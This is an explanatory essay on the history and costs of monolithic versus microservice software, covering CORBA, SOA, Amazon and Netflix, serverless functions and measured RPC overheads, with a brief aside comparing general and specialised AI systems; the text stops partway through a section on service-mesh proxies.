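# Swings between monolithic and microservice software, and what they suggest about AI systems

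## Monoliths, microservices and the boundaries between parts

An application's architecture consists of what its parts are, where they run and how they exchange information. A monolith is an application that its developers build, release and run as one unit, whatever its internal structure. Microservices are small programs that together form one application, but teams release and run them separately, and they communicate over a network. Developers have split applications into separately running services several times, and have later merged some of those services again. In the best-known recent cases, companies that adopted microservices in the 2010s then moved part of their software back into a single program.

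The name "microservices" dates from 2011 and 2012, when a group of software architects looked for a word for a style many of them had been trying. In *Microservices*, Lewis and Fowler (2014) wrote the description that most later accounts start from. They did not present the style as new, and traced its roots back at least to the design principles of Unix.

### An online shop built three ways

The software for a small online shop might do three jobs. The catalogue lists products and prices, the basket holds what each customer has chosen, and payment charges the customer's card. Google's *Online Boutique*, a demonstration shop, is a real program of this kind, but it has eleven services and this example uses only three.

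In the simplest version, all the code forms one program. When the operating system starts that program, it creates a process, which is the running program together with a region of memory that other programs ordinarily cannot read or change. At checkout, the payment code gets the basket's total through a function call, in which the processor jumps to another piece of code in the same process, runs it and returns with the result. Both pieces of code use the same memory, so the program doesn't need to package or send any data.

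If no rules limit which code may use which, a programmer in a hurry can let the payment code read the basket's internal list directly and add up the prices there. This works until a colleague changes how the basket stores discounts, and the shop starts charging customers the wrong amount. The shop is now an unstructured monolith. To fix the fault, the developers must rebuild the whole program and deploy it, which means replacing the running version with the new one. If traffic grows, the owner can run several identical copies and spread the visitors among them, but the shop is still a monolith because every copy contains the whole program.

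A modular monolith is an application that runs as one unit but whose code is divided into modules with enforced interfaces. In this version of the shop, the basket module offers other modules a function that returns a customer's total, and an automatic check rejects any code that bypasses this function. The modules are separated by a logical boundary, a division in the code that determines which modules may use which others, and through what interface. The shop still runs as one process, and the payment code still makes an ordinary function call. People can work on the modules independently but must combine them for deployment, according to O'Reilly's *Just Enough Microservices*. Some practitioners dislike the name "modular monolith", though it remains in use. *How modular can your monolith go?* (2024) defines the monolithic architecture as one that structures an application as a single component,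 argues that there is no such thing as a modular monolith, and proposes the name "domain-oriented component architecture" instead.

In the third version, the catalogue, the basket and payment become three programs, each running in its own process and perhaps on its own machine. The developers have added physical boundaries, which separate parts at run time by putting them in different processes or on different machines. The payment code can no longer call the basket's function directly, because that function is now in memory the payment process cannot access. Instead, it makes a remote procedure call (RPC), which the programmer writes like a function call but which is sent as a message to the other program.

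Birrell and Nelson, in *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* (1984), set out the mechanism that engineers still use in outline. Applied to the shop, it runs as follows:

1. The payment code makes an ordinary local call to a stub, a stand-in that has the same interface as the basket's function.
2. The stub packs the name of the function and its arguments, here the customer's number, into one or more packets.
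3. Communication software sends the packets to the basket's machine, and sends them again if they get lost. The calling code waits.
4. A second stub on that machine unpacks the packets and makes an ordinary local call to the real function.
5. The result travels back the same way, and the payment code carries on as if the call had been local.

In Birrell and Nelson's system, a tool generated both stubs from a description of the interface, so programmers didn't have to write them. Birrell and Nelson wanted remote calls to behave as much like local ones as possible. They pointed out in 1984 that the program would still work if someone put both sides on one machine and removed the stubs, which means that services separated this way could technically be merged again.

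The likeness has limits, as they acknowledged. The basket process can crash while the payment process keeps running and waits for an answer, which cannot happen within a single process. The payment code also cannot pass the memory address of a basket, because the address is meaningless on another machine. Remote calls are also slower than local ones, so Lewis and Fowler advised developers who split a monolith to replace many small calls with a few larger ones. Payment would then fetch the whole basket once instead of requesting each item separately.

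The shop gains separate deployment. The payment team can release a new version while the catalogue and the basket keep running untouched. O'Reilly's chapter treats this as the one idea readers should take away, and it is why the chapter warns strongly against shared databases. A service owns data when only its own code reads and writes them and every other service has to go through its interface. If payment reads the basket's database tables directly, a basket programmer who renames a column breaks payment, and the two teams must again plan their releases together.

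Checkout also needs several steps in the right order: fetch the basket, confirm the prices, charge the card, empty the basket. In a monolith, one function can call the others in turn. For microservices, Dragoni, Giallorenzo and colleagues (2016), in *Microservices*, distinguish two approaches. Under orchestration, a central service sends requests to the others and uses their responses to oversee the process. Under choreography, no central service directs the process. The payment service sends out a message that a customer has paid, and the basket service, which receives such messages, empties the basket. Engineers also use "container orchestration" in a different sense, for tools such as Kubernetes, which Xiang, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *No Free Lunch*, describe as the usual means of managing a collection of deployed microservices. Kubernetes controls whether and where the basket program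 runs, but not the order of the steps at checkout.

### Three decisions inside one word

Between the first version of the shop and the third, the developers decided three things: where to divide the code, where to divide the running system, and which part owns which data. The word "microservices" covers all three decisions. Ghemawat, Grandl and colleagues at Google (2023) object in *Towards Modern Development of Cloud Applications* that microservices "conflate" logical boundaries with physical ones. "Monolith" also has several meanings. Annett (2014), in *What Is a Monolith (Monoliths vs. Microservices)?*, noted that people use it for code that compiles into one artifact, for software that ships everywhere in one version, and for a system that runs as one process, and that these three properties are largely independent.

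The shop can take at least five forms, of which the textbook contrast between monolith and microservices covers only the first and the last.

| Version of the shop | Code | Running system | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured monolith | no enforced division | one process | one database, open to all code |
| Modular monolith, shared data | three modules | one process | one database, open to all modules |
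| Modular monolith, divided data | three modules | one process | separate data for each module |
| Services with a shared database | three programs | three processes | one database, open to all services |
| Microservices, textbook form | three programs | three processes | one database for each service |

Moving from the first row to the second changes only the code. Lewis and Fowler acknowledged in 2014 that developers can always divide a large monolith along business lines, but said that few did. They said that keeping to those lines takes a good deal of discipline when the parts aren't physically separated.

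Developers can also move the physical boundary without changing how the code and data are divided. A crude way is to install the whole unstructured shop on three groups of machines and send catalogue requests only to the first group, which is close to something Annett warns against. Google's *Introducing Service Weaver* (2023) announced a more careful way, a framework in which developers write a modular monolith and can then deploy it as a set of microservices. The programmer divides the code into components with interfaces, and software that manages the running application assigns the components to processes. A call between components is a plain function call when they share a process and otherwise becomes an RPC, with no change to the code. Ghemawat and colleagues rewrote the eleven-part boutique in a single programming language and ran it first with the components in separate processes,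 then with all eleven in one.

They had rewritten their application for the purpose, so it remains unclear whether the same can be done with services that were developed separately. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (Fagbola, 2026) describes such a case. The platform, which keeps customers' accounts and transactions for banks, normally runs as nine separate units. For customers who wanted fewer units to run, the developers made a second edition that runs as three, with five of the services together in one process. They left the service code in its original repositories and built both editions from the same versions of it. Both editions also use the same kinds of data store with the same layout. In an emulation of Amazon's cloud, the two editions gave the same observed outcomes and matching ledgers across 47 test cases with financial transactions.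 Fagbola notes that this does not establish that every possible request would behave alike.

The same case also shows that a physical boundary, running in separate processes, had provided some of the separation between the modules without anyone noticing. Once five services shared a process, a configuration value from one could replace another's value of the same name, and all five had to use the same version of any library they shared. The merge left the source code unchanged, but the developers had to add start-up checks to make up for part of the lost separation.

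Data ownership varies just as freely. O'Reilly's chapter mentions teams that divide the database of a modular monolith along the same lines as its modules, the third row of the table, though it says the database is usually less divided than the code. The fourth row is common too, although the literature generally expects each microservice to have its own database, as André, Raglianti and colleagues (2025) report in *An Empirical Study on Database Usage in Microservices*. Nogueira, Felizardo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 53 people who use microservices for *Insights on Microservice Architecture Through the Eyes of Industry Practitioners*, and only 31 reported a database for each service. Ten had one central database for all their services, and 18 said that several services managed the same tables. Nogueira and colleagues also cite a 2018 survey of 18 practitioners, more than half of whom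 mainly used a single database for all their microservices. Both surveys are small, and 41 of the 53 answers in the newer one came from Brazil, so the proportions are rough, but the surveys do show that a company can divide its running system into services without dividing its data.

The three decisions are separate, but some are harder to reverse than others. Inside one program, a developer can move a function from the basket module to the payment module in an afternoon. Moving it between services is harder because several services then have to change in a coordinated way, as *Fast and Efficient What-If Analyses of Invocation Overhead and Transactional Boundaries* (2025) points out. A badly placed boundary can leave the shop with a distributed monolith, in which three services run separately but the teams must always deploy them together. The shop then has the overhead of network calls without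 being able to release each service independently.

Developers can also choose to release everything together. Service Weaver replaces the whole application at once so that parts from different versions never communicate. An application that developers release as one unit but run as several, on many machines, fits neither definition at the start of this section.

### What counts as a swing

Suppose the shop's owner merges the basket and payment services because every change to one has required a change to the other. This is reconsolidation, the merging of services that had run separately into fewer deployed units. It is also ordinary maintenance. In the article that made microservices popular, Lewis and Fowler recommended merging services that keep changing together. A single redesign of this kind is evidence only about that shop.

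A swing here means a change in what developers commonly build or in what experts commonly recommend. The two can differ, and recommendations are easier to observe. In 2014 Lewis and Fowler wrote that for many of their colleagues microservices were becoming the default style for business applications. Some years later O'Reilly's *The Modular Monolith Architecture Style*, a chapter in the second edition of a textbook first written in 2020, explained that the style had since become popular enough to need its own chapter. This shift in advice is evidence of a swing, but weaker than it may seem, because the advice to begin with a modular monolith and split it later already appears in the 2014 article as a "reasonable argument".

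Evidence about what developers build is harder to interpret. Nuthalapati (2026), in *Balancing Microservices and Monolithic Architectures*, describes a "notable reversal toward monoliths", but also cites an industry survey in which 80 percent of respondents ran Kubernetes in production in 2024, up from 66 percent a year earlier. Kubernetes can run monoliths as well as microservices, so the survey does not measure microservice use directly. Still, nothing in it suggests that companies were abandoning the tools they had adopted to run microservices.

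AI developers face a related choice between a few general models and many specialised systems, as in the researcher Eric Drexler's "comprehensive AI services". If software services tend to merge when calls between them are too slow or expensive, specialised AI services might merge for the same reason. The comparison depends on what caused the software mergers and whether the same causes apply to AI systems.

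## Successive waves of distributed software, from CORBA to serverless functions

In the early 1990s several companies extended the remote procedure call from single functions to objects. An object is data together with the functions that work on it, and in the online shop each customer's basket could be one. With distributed objects, the programmer would write the same call whether the basket was in the same process as the payment code or on a machine in another country. Engineers call this property location transparency, and its failure shaped the designs that followed.

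### Distributed objects

The most ambitious version was CORBA, the Common Object Request Broker Architecture, a standard from a large consortium of software vendors and users called the Object Management Group. Microsoft promoted an equivalent called DCOM, and Java programmers had one called RMI. Henning recalls in *The Rise and Fall of CORBA* (2006) that in the early 1990s, programmers who wanted to connect different kinds of machines often had to write the whole communication protocol themselves. With CORBA they could describe an interface once, in a neutral notation, and use it from several programming languages.

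CORBA's first version, from 1991, did not specify how products from different vendors should communicate, as Chappell (1998) complained in *The Trouble With CORBA*. Henning dates the first workable version to 1997. Companies then built important systems with CORBA, but by 2006 he considered it a niche technology, found mostly inside company networks and in embedded and real-time systems, where its use was still growing.

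Henning blamed technical faults above all. One part of the standard took more than 200 lines of interface definitions to do what 30 could have done. CORBA traffic was unencrypted, and a company had to open a separate port in its firewall for each service. CORBA also had no adequate way to change an interface gradually, so a new version generally broke existing clients and forced the company to replace every part at once. He traced these faults to the consortium, whose members merged competing drafts and approved specifications that nobody had implemented. Henning sat on the consortium's architecture board and later became chief scientist of a company with a rival product, so he knew the subject well but also had a commercial interest in criticizing CORBA.

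The alternatives to CORBA were more restrictive. DCOM worked only on Windows, and Microsoft dropped it after several failed attempts to make it scale. Java RMI required all parties to agree on the same Java interface and have matching stubs, and *The Trouble with Distributed Objects* (2003) criticized it for this tight coupling.

### Why a remote call cannot pass for a local one

A better committee might have fixed much of what Henning disliked. But Waldo, Wyant and colleagues at Sun Microsystems had already argued in *A Note on Distributed Computing* (1994) that location transparency was the wrong goal, however well it was implemented. They named four differences between local and remote calls.

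The most obvious difference between local and remote calls is latency, the time a call takes. Waldo and colleagues estimated that a remote call takes four to five orders of magnitude longer than a local one. If a local call took one second, a remote one would take about three hours to a day. Supporters of distributed objects replied that hardware would improve, and that tools would show which objects exchanged the most messages so that developers could move them into the same process. Waldo and colleagues thought reasonable people could disagree about that, and regarded latency as the least fundamental of the four differences.

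The difference between local and remote memory access is harder to hide. Since a memory address means nothing on another machine, either the system must control every memory reference or the programmer must keep track of which ones are local. "A Note on Distributed Computing" conceded that full control was possible. But programmers would then have to give up ordinary memory addresses and learn a new style, which defeats the purpose of making remote operations feel familiar.

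Waldo and colleagues did not think anyone could hide partial failure, in which one component breaks while the others carry on. Suppose a shop's payment code asks a remote service to charge a card and gets no reply. The service may have crashed before or after charging the card, or the network may have lost the reply. The payment code cannot distinguish these cases, and no central authority can report which one occurred. If the code retries, the customer may pay twice. Waldo and colleagues described the same problem with a work queue, where a program that retried after every timeout caused some jobs to run three or four times. The queue could not discard the duplicates because a repeated request looked exactly like a new one. The solution was to give each request its own number, which required changing the interface, and a more reliable queue behind the old interface would not have helped.

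The remaining difference is concurrency, which concerns calls that arrive at the same time. Threads inside one program also run concurrently, but they share an operating system that can order their actions and help with recovery. Separate machines have no shared system to do this.

Because of partial failure and concurrency, a designer who wants one model for all calls has two options. The first is to treat every call as local, which leaves the program with no way to handle remote failures. The second is to design every interface to allow for remote failures. Even local calls then need code to handle failures that cannot affect them, and local programming becomes as hard as distributed programming.

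Their evidence came from Sun's own network file system, NFS, which used the same open, read and write operations as an ordinary disk. Administrators could choose what happened when a file server stopped responding. If NFS reported an error, programs not written to handle one could easily corrupt their files. If programs waited instead, one crashed server froze many workstations. Most administrators chose to have programs wait. Waldo and colleagues also called NFS arguably the most successful distributed application yet produced, which is hard to reconcile with their prediction that work ignoring these differences was "doomed to failure". The case does support their narrower claim that NFS remained limited to fairly small, centrally managed groups of machines.

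In the same year Peter Deutsch, also at Sun, drafted a list of seven false assumptions that designers of distributed systems tend to make, according to Rotem-Gal-Oz's *Fallacies of Distributed Computing Explained*. The advice that reached most business programmers came from Martin Fowler. His *Errant Architectures*, adapted from his 2003 book, describes a design he used to see two or three times a year, in which an architect put customers, orders, products and deliveries on separate machines to make the system faster. The remote calls usually crippled it. Fowler's "First Law of Distributed Object Design" was not to distribute objects. He advised running several copies of the whole program and, where a boundary was unavoidable, making few, large calls across it.

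Waldo's argument explains why location transparency could not work reliably, but it explains less about why customers left CORBA. Henning attributed their departure to complexity, missing features and the rise of the web. Developers stopped claiming that remote and local calls are alike, but kept interface descriptions and generated stubs, as Waldo and colleagues had recommended.

### Web services and the enterprise service bus

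The next wave, service-oriented architecture (SOA), divided software into larger units. Each service covers a whole business function, such as billing, and may be an existing application with a new interface. Web services usually connected them, exchanging documents in XML, a text format for structured data, over the same protocol as web pages. This suited companies that wanted to link systems from different vendors and whose firewalls already let web traffic through. Henning considered the firewall argument naive but thought it was a major reason for the success of SOAP, the message format that Microsoft and a partner introduced in 1999.

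People disagreed about how new web services were. In *Web Services Are Not Distributed Objects*, Vogels (2003) called the comparison with distributed objects a misconception, and Communications of the ACM printed a reply in 2004, *Like It or Not, Web Services Are Distributed Objects*. Both descriptions were partly right, since developers could use SOAP to send documents or to imitate function calls. In principle, though, SOA's advocates had abandoned location transparency. *The four tenets of SOA revisited* (ploeh blog, 2024) looks back at rules that Don Box set out twenty years earlier, including the rule that boundaries between services are explicit.

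In practice, the software connecting the services grew. Many companies bought an enterprise service bus, a central product through which services sent their messages. Lewis and Fowler noted that such products often applied business rules as well as routing and translating messages. If the shop's rule for the order of payment and delivery sits in the bus, neither the payment team nor the delivery team can change it alone. The web service standards multiplied too. Bray's *Corba and so on* (2006) repeated a joke that they were becoming CORBA "only with angle brackets to make it slower", and by that year Henning expected them to repeat CORBA's history because similar committees were writing them.

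In January 2009 Anne Thomas Manes, an analyst at the Burton Group, declared SOA dead in a post titled "SOA Is Dead; Long Live Services" (Taft, 2009, *SOA: Wanted Dead or Alive*). IT World Canada reported her judgement that SOA had been a failed experiment for most organisations, which had spent millions on systems that were no better than before and sometimes cost more. She expected approaches that depend on services, including cloud computing, to outlast the term.

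### Amazon and Netflix

Amazon had meanwhile divided its software to solve its own problems. Tom Killalea, who joined in 1998, recalled in *Communications of the ACM* (2020) that the company then sold only books and ran a single program on five servers. Every team worked on that program and had to coordinate every release, according to *Modern applications at AWS* (2019) by Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer.

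In May 1998, a group of senior Amazon engineers wrote an internal paper proposing a new design to handle ten times the current number of orders. Vogels later published the paper as *The Distributed Computing Manifesto* (2022). Amazon's applications read the database directly, so changing its layout meant changing programs even when their function stayed the same. The engineers proposed that applications reach data only through service interfaces. They also proposed that each order carry the data it needed from one processing step to the next, rather than stay in a central database. They recognized that this would make orders in progress harder to correct. With a central database, an employee could correct a delivery address once and every program would use the new one. In the new design, the correction would have to be sent in a message that reached the order as it moved between steps.

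The change took years. In ACM Queue's *A Conversation with Werner Vogels* (2006), Vogels told the computer scientist Jim Gray that Amazon had concentrated on scaling its databases until 2001, when the main program could no longer keep up. When Gray asked whether the limit was performance or manageability, Vogels replied that too many complex parts shared one system, with no isolation between them and no clear owners. Amazon then barred services from reading one another's databases. By 2006 its software could call more than 100 services to build one web page, and Vogels had no simple answer for how to test them all together.

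Amazon had to split its program more than once. In *Building Systems that Last*, Vogels recounts that Amazon's first services, each built around a type of data, grew into large bottlenecks themselves. Smaller services made developers more productive until managing servers and databases for each one became a burden, so Amazon built shared infrastructure for all of them. The number of services kept growing, and Amazon's storage product S3 went from 8 services in 2006 to 262 in 2019, according to Killalea and Vogels. Vogels joined Amazon after the early decisions and represents a company that sells this kind of infrastructure, so the 1998 paper is the better evidence of what the engineers originally wanted.

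In August 2008, database corruption stopped Netflix from shipping DVDs for three days. Adrian Cockcroft, who directed the architecture of Netflix's cloud systems, told ;login: magazine (2012) that the company's systems at the time consisted of a few large Oracle database servers with a Java program in front. Netflix also expected streaming to outgrow its data centres, so it chose to rent capacity from Amazon. It tried out video encoding and log analysis there in 2009, moved the simplest customer-facing functions in early 2010, and began moving the authoritative copies of its data in 2011. In *Completing the Netflix Cloud Migration* (2016), the company announced that it had shut down the last data centre equipment used for streaming in early January 2016. Darrow (2016) noted in Fortune that the DVD business still ran in a traditional data centre.

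By then Netflix had split its monolith into hundreds of microservices, and it reported better availability and much lower costs per video started. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from dividing the program, because Netflix also changed its databases, its hosting and the way its teams worked during the same seven years. The fault in 2008 was in a database, and a monolith with a well-replicated database might have survived it. Netflix credits the savings to the ease of renting more or fewer servers as demand changes.

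### Microservices

Netflix at first called its approach "fine-grained SOA", and Lewis and Fowler's 2014 article reads in part as a correction of what SOA had become. They wanted each service built around one business capability, so that a small change would not require releasing everything again. They recommended "smart endpoints and dumb pipes" instead of the clever bus, meaning that business rules belong in the services and the connections between them should only carry messages. They also told developers to expect that any call might fail. Netflix deliberately shut down services during working hours to check that the rest kept running.

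Microservices are therefore consistent with Waldo's argument. In *Microservices and the First Law of Distributed Objects*, Fowler (2014) wrote that no advocate he had talked to claimed remote calls could look local. He still preferred monoliths by default, because small services can push complexity into the connections between them, where it is harder to see. He pointed out that Etsy and Facebook had succeeded with much more monolithic designs, and that nobody could know how the companies using microservices would have fared with a monolith. In *Microservice Premium*, he went further and advised building most systems as single, well-modularised applications.

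Old problems with interfaces also returned. Ghemawat and colleagues observed at Google in 2023 that an interface is hard to change once other services depend on it, and that old versions linger. They cite a study of over 100 serious failures in eight widely used systems, which found that two-thirds of the failures came from interactions between different versions of the software.

Large companies nevertheless kept dividing their software into smaller services. Nuthalapati reports that Atlassian, which makes software for teams, grew from about 15 microservices in January 2016 to more than 1,300. Automation made such numbers manageable, particularly the use of containers. A container packages a program with the libraries it needs and runs in isolation from other containers on the same machine. Kubernetes can start, replace and move containers automatically.

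### Serverless functions

Even with containers, someone has to decide how much computing capacity to reserve. With serverless functions, developers give a cloud provider a short piece of code and name the events that should start it. When an event arrives, the provider finds a server, runs as many copies of the code as needed and charges for the time they run. Amazon's Lambda, launched in 2014, made this model popular. The shop could use a function to send receipts and would pay nothing for it on a night without orders.

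Serverless functions narrow the physical boundary to a single task. A function's memory may not survive until the next call, so anything a later step needs must go into outside storage, and a longer job needs something to coordinate its steps. For a job with many small steps, these transfers can cost more than the work itself. Amazon's Prime Video, for example, moved a monitoring tool from functions into one long-running process in a container. Providers have also made functions more like ordinary services. Amazon's Lambda has accepted container images since 2020, and in December 2025 Amazon added "durable functions", which save their progress and can resume after a long wait.

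Containers remain the more general tool in 2026 because they can hold either a small service or a whole monolith. Nuthalapati, writing that year, repeats the advice to start with a modular monolith, except when a system's builders know in advance that traffic will be very large and variable. For applications with more than roughly 20 services, he relays advice to consider a service mesh, a layer of small helper programs that handle security and monitoring for every call. This layer now does some of the work that companies once gave to a central bus, but the business rules stay in the services.

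### How far the word "cycle" fits

In 1994 Waldo and colleagues wrote that about every ten years, designers noticed that distributed applications were rare and decided to make communication look like whatever style of programming was popular: messages in the 1970s, procedure calls in the 1980s, objects in the 1990s. Some years later the share of distributed applications had hardly risen, and designers started again. This cycle had ended by 2014, when Lewis and Fowler listed Amazon, Netflix and several other organisations as pioneers of microservices.

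Several of the obstacles that earlier developers faced have not returned:

| | Earlier practice | Practice since the 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Getting servers | Netflix needed weeks to obtain hardware | a customer can rent thousands of virtual servers in minutes |
| Releasing software | central coordination of large releases | automated testing and deployment for each service |
| Packaging | programs depend on what each machine has installed | a container carries its own libraries |
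| Paying | companies buy capacity for the busiest day | companies pay for the time they use |

Faster networks only partly belong on this list. They cut the absolute time of a remote call, but processors also became faster, and in 2014 Fowler still described remote calls as orders of magnitude slower than local ones.

Most of the difficulties that recurred come from the remote call itself. Developers in each wave divided programs too finely and then had to combine calls or parts. They also had trouble changing interfaces that other programs relied on, and needed a way to coordinate work across several services. Location transparency has also returned in a limited form. Google's Service Weaver can put components that communicate heavily into the same process, much as supporters of distributed objects proposed in the 1990s. It also releases all components at once, which avoids CORBA's versioning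 problem. Partial failure remains a problem because a call between machines can still go unanswered.

A company that merges services today therefore works under different conditions from those of 1998. Prime Video's merged tool still runs in a container on rented servers, so its developers could split it again without buying machines.

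## What a call between services costs in time and computing power

When developers merge two services, the remote calls between them become function calls. How much time this saves depends on the overhead of each remote call, the number of calls per request and how much useful work each call did.

### One call, step by step

Suppose the shop's payment service asks the basket service for a customer's total. Birrell and Nelson's outline of stubs and packets omits many of the places where a modern call loses time. Seemakhupt, Stephens and colleagues (2023), in *A Cloud-Scale Characterization of Remote Procedure Calls*, timed the stages of calls in Google's data centres. Applied to the shop, they are roughly these:

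1. The request waits in a queue until the payment machine has processor time and network capacity to spare.
2. Software packs the customer's number into a message, which engineers call serialization or marshalling. It then compresses and encrypts the message and passes it to the operating system's network code.
3. The message crosses the network, where it may have to wait behind other traffic.
4. The message waits in a queue on the basket machine until a thread is free to handle it. Software there also has to decrypt and parse it.
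5. The basket code runs and works out the total.
6. The reply waits in a queue for the network, and software packs, compresses and encrypts it in turn.
7. The reply crosses the network and waits until the payment program is free to receive it.

If the same code runs as a function inside the payment program, only step 5 remains. Seemakhupt and colleagues call the time spent on everything else the "RPC latency tax".

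*Computer / Speed notes*, an undated collection of personal notes, lists a function call at about 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Dean's *Latency Comparison Numbers*, a list of rules of thumb from about 2012, gives about 500,000 nanoseconds, or half a millisecond, for a round trip between two machines in the same data centre. The round trip therefore takes about 100,000 times as long, which matches the upper end of the estimate Waldo and colleagues gave in 1994. Both figures are rough, but even if one were wrong by a factor of ten, the ratio would still be at least 10,000. Preparing the message also takes time. In Dean's list, compressing one kilobyte takes 3,000 nanoseconds, as long as 600 function calls.

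Whether customers notice depends on how long step 5 takes. If the basket code needs 50 milliseconds to work out the total, an extra half millisecond adds 1 percent. If the code only has to read one number from memory, which takes about 100 nanoseconds, the remote version takes about 5,000 times as long as the local one.

### Chains and fan-outs

Most requests need more than one call. In a chain, each call starts after the previous one finishes, so the delays add up. If checkout calls four services in turn and each call has half a millisecond of overhead, the customer waits two milliseconds longer.

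A program can also send several calls at once, which engineers call a fan-out. The delays then overlap, but the program usually has to wait for the slowest reply. Suppose a program sends *n* calls, and each is slow with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *n* calls are fast with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so at least one is slow with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

*The Tail at Scale* (Dean and Barroso, 2013) describes a hypothetical server that typically answers in 10 milliseconds but takes a second for one request in 100. A user's request that needs one such server has a 1 percent chance of being slow, while a request that needs replies from 100 of them has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99^100). The table applies the same formula to other numbers of calls.

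| Calls needed for one request | Requests delayed if 1 call in 100 is slow | Requests delayed if 1 call in 10,000 is slow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 2,000 | almost 100% | 18% |

When each request fans out to 100 servers, keeping slow requests at 1 percent means engineers must make slow calls a hundred times rarer than they would for a single server. This is why they focus so much on tail latency, the response time of the slowest requests.

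Dean and Barroso also measured a real Google service that sends each request to a very large number of servers. When the service waited for one randomly chosen server, 99 percent of replies arrived within 10 milliseconds. When it waited for all the servers, the 99th percentile was 140 milliseconds. Waiting for only the fastest 95 percent of servers reduced it to 70 milliseconds, so the slowest 5 percent accounted for half of the delay.

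The formula overstates the problem when delays have a common cause. If a congested network switch slowed all 100 servers at the same moments, only 1 percent of requests would be slow. Merging programs would remove only the calls that developers created by dividing the code. A monolith would eliminate the shop's calls to its catalogue, basket and payment services, but a Google search would still have to consult many machines because the search data fill thousands of servers.

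Engineers can shorten the slowest response times without merging services. With a hedged request, a program that has waited unusually long sends the same request to a second server and uses whichever reply comes first. In a Google test that read 1,000 values from 100 servers, hedging after 10 milliseconds cut the 99.9th-percentile response time from 1,800 milliseconds to 74, with only 2 percent more requests. The duplicates still use computing power. Seemakhupt and colleagues found that cancelled calls accounted for 55 percent of the processor cycles wasted by Google's failed calls, and they suspect that hedging caused most of the cancellations.

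### What Google measured across its data centres

The study by Seemakhupt and colleagues covers Google's own products, including Search, Gmail, Maps and YouTube, and the storage and data systems behind them. It leaves out the programs customers run on Google's cloud. For 700 days, from December 2020 to November 2022, monitoring software recorded statistics every half hour on more than 10,000 RPC methods, the functions that services can call in one another. The researchers also analysed 722 billion samples of calls from a single day.

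On average, the RPC tax made up 2.0 percent of completion time. The network accounted for a little over half of that, and message processing and queueing for most of the rest. For the median method, the tax was 8.6 percent. For the tenth of methods with the highest overhead, the median was 38 percent and the 90th percentile was 96 percent.

Remote calls also used about 7.1 percent of all processor cycles in the fleet. Compression took 3.1 percent, network code 1.7 percent and serialization 1.2 percent. The share of processor cycles is probably higher than the share of time because a service waiting for another takes time but uses few cycles.

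Overhead can average 2.0 percent while the median is 8.6 percent because a small number of slow methods account for most of the time. The slowest 1,000 methods received 1.1 percent of the calls but took 89 percent of the total time. Suppose the shop makes one call for a sales report, which takes 5,000 milliseconds including 5 of overhead, and 100 basket lookups, which take 1 millisecond each including 0.6 of overhead. Overhead is then 65 of the 5,100 milliseconds, or 1.3 percent, although it makes up 60 percent of the time for each lookup.

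Overhead also varies between calls to the same method. For a method in the middle of Google's range, messages typically spent about 0.36 milliseconds in queues, but about 102 milliseconds in the slowest 1 percent of calls. A request that needs little processing can get stuck behind one that needs a lot, and the software that distributes the work often can't tell them apart beforehand. Seemakhupt and colleagues found that neither the size of a call nor its duration predicted how much processor time it used. Distance also adds delay, since a round trip between the Google data centres that are farthest apart takes about 200 milliseconds.

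The 2.0 percent probably understates the share of time a finely divided application would spend on communication, for two reasons. First, when a service calls a second service while handling a request, the researchers counted the whole second call, including its network time, as work done by the first. A user's request that sets off many nested calls can therefore spend much more than 2.0 percent of its time on communication. Second, the researchers describe Google's applications as service-oriented rather than as microservices, because Google has not split them into the smallest possible units. Calls per processor cycle rose by 64 percent over the 700 days, which the researchers attribute partly to more efficient calls and partly to a shift towards smaller services.

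### Small calls and large transfers

*Application Defined Networks* (Zhu, 2026) models the delay at each stage of message handling as a fixed amount plus an amount per byte. The same idea roughly models a whole call. If each call adds a fixed overhead *L* and each byte adds *b*, then *n* calls that carry *S* bytes in total add *nL* + *bS*.

Frequent small calls make the first term large. Developers can reduce it by combining calls, as Lewis and Fowler advised, but the second term stays the same if the same data are sent. Within one process both terms almost vanish, because a function can pass the memory address of the data, whatever their size. By Dean's figures, reading a megabyte from memory takes a quarter of a millisecond, while sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second network takes about 10 milliseconds. Many data centres now have much faster networks, but the sender still has to pack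 the data and the receiver to unpack them.

Measurements of Google's services fit this model. A service that looks up single values for a recommendation system, with requests of about 128 bytes, spent more time in the RPC software than anywhere else. In a service that runs machine-learning models, with requests of about 512 bytes, computation took most of the time. The measurements end in 2022, before today's much larger models, but they suggest that a remote call adds little to the total time when the receiving service has a lot to compute.

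### DeathStarBench

Google's services do a lot of work per call. To study smaller services, Gan, Zhang and colleagues built DeathStarBench, a set of six applications that includes a social network, an online shop and a bank (*An Open-Source Benchmark Suite for Cloud and IoT Microservices*, 2019). The social network consists of 36 different microservices, and several hundred people at the researchers' university used it.

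The social network spent 36.3 percent of its execution time on network processing. A web server, a cache and a database, each run as a single program, spent only a small part of their time on it. When few people were using the social network, the share ranged from 5 to 75 percent between its services, because some of them do little more than receive one message and send another. The shop and the bank spent a smaller share of their time on network processing because their services do more computation. When the system was busy, messages queued in the network cards, and the social network's tail latency rose to 3.2 times its earlier level.

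Gan and colleagues also wrote a monolithic version of the social network, with only the databases separate. It spent far less time on network processing than the microservice version, at both low and high load. The comparison is imperfect because the monolith is written in Java and the microservices in nine languages.

The monolith was also less affected by slow servers. When the researchers slowed 1 percent of the servers in a cluster of more than 100, the microservice version answered almost no requests in time. Gan and colleagues explain that the slow servers ran at least one service that requests had to wait for. In the monolithic version, a slow server delayed only the requests sent to its own copy of the program, unless it held part of the shared database.

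Microservices also took longer to recover from overload. If a cache responds slowly, requests pile up in the web server in front of it, and the web server looks overloaded too. Software that automatically adds capacity may start more web servers, which send the cache even more requests. With a monolith, that software can simply start more copies of the whole program.

Gan and colleagues then ran their applications as serverless functions on Amazon's Lambda, where the functions passed results to one another through Amazon's S3 storage. This made responses considerably slower, even though the services exchanged little data. Most of the extra delay disappeared when the functions passed results through the memory of other servers instead. Lambda was still almost ten times cheaper than renting servers for the same ten-minute test, because Amazon charged only for the requests it handled. Developers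 who don't need fast responses may therefore have good reason to accept slow transfers.

### Proxies

A service mesh adds more work to each call. Usually every copy of a service has its own helper program, called a sidecar proxy, which intercepts its messages. The sender's proxy unpacks each message, applies rules such as access control or request limits, repacks it and sends it on. The receiver's proxy then does the same.

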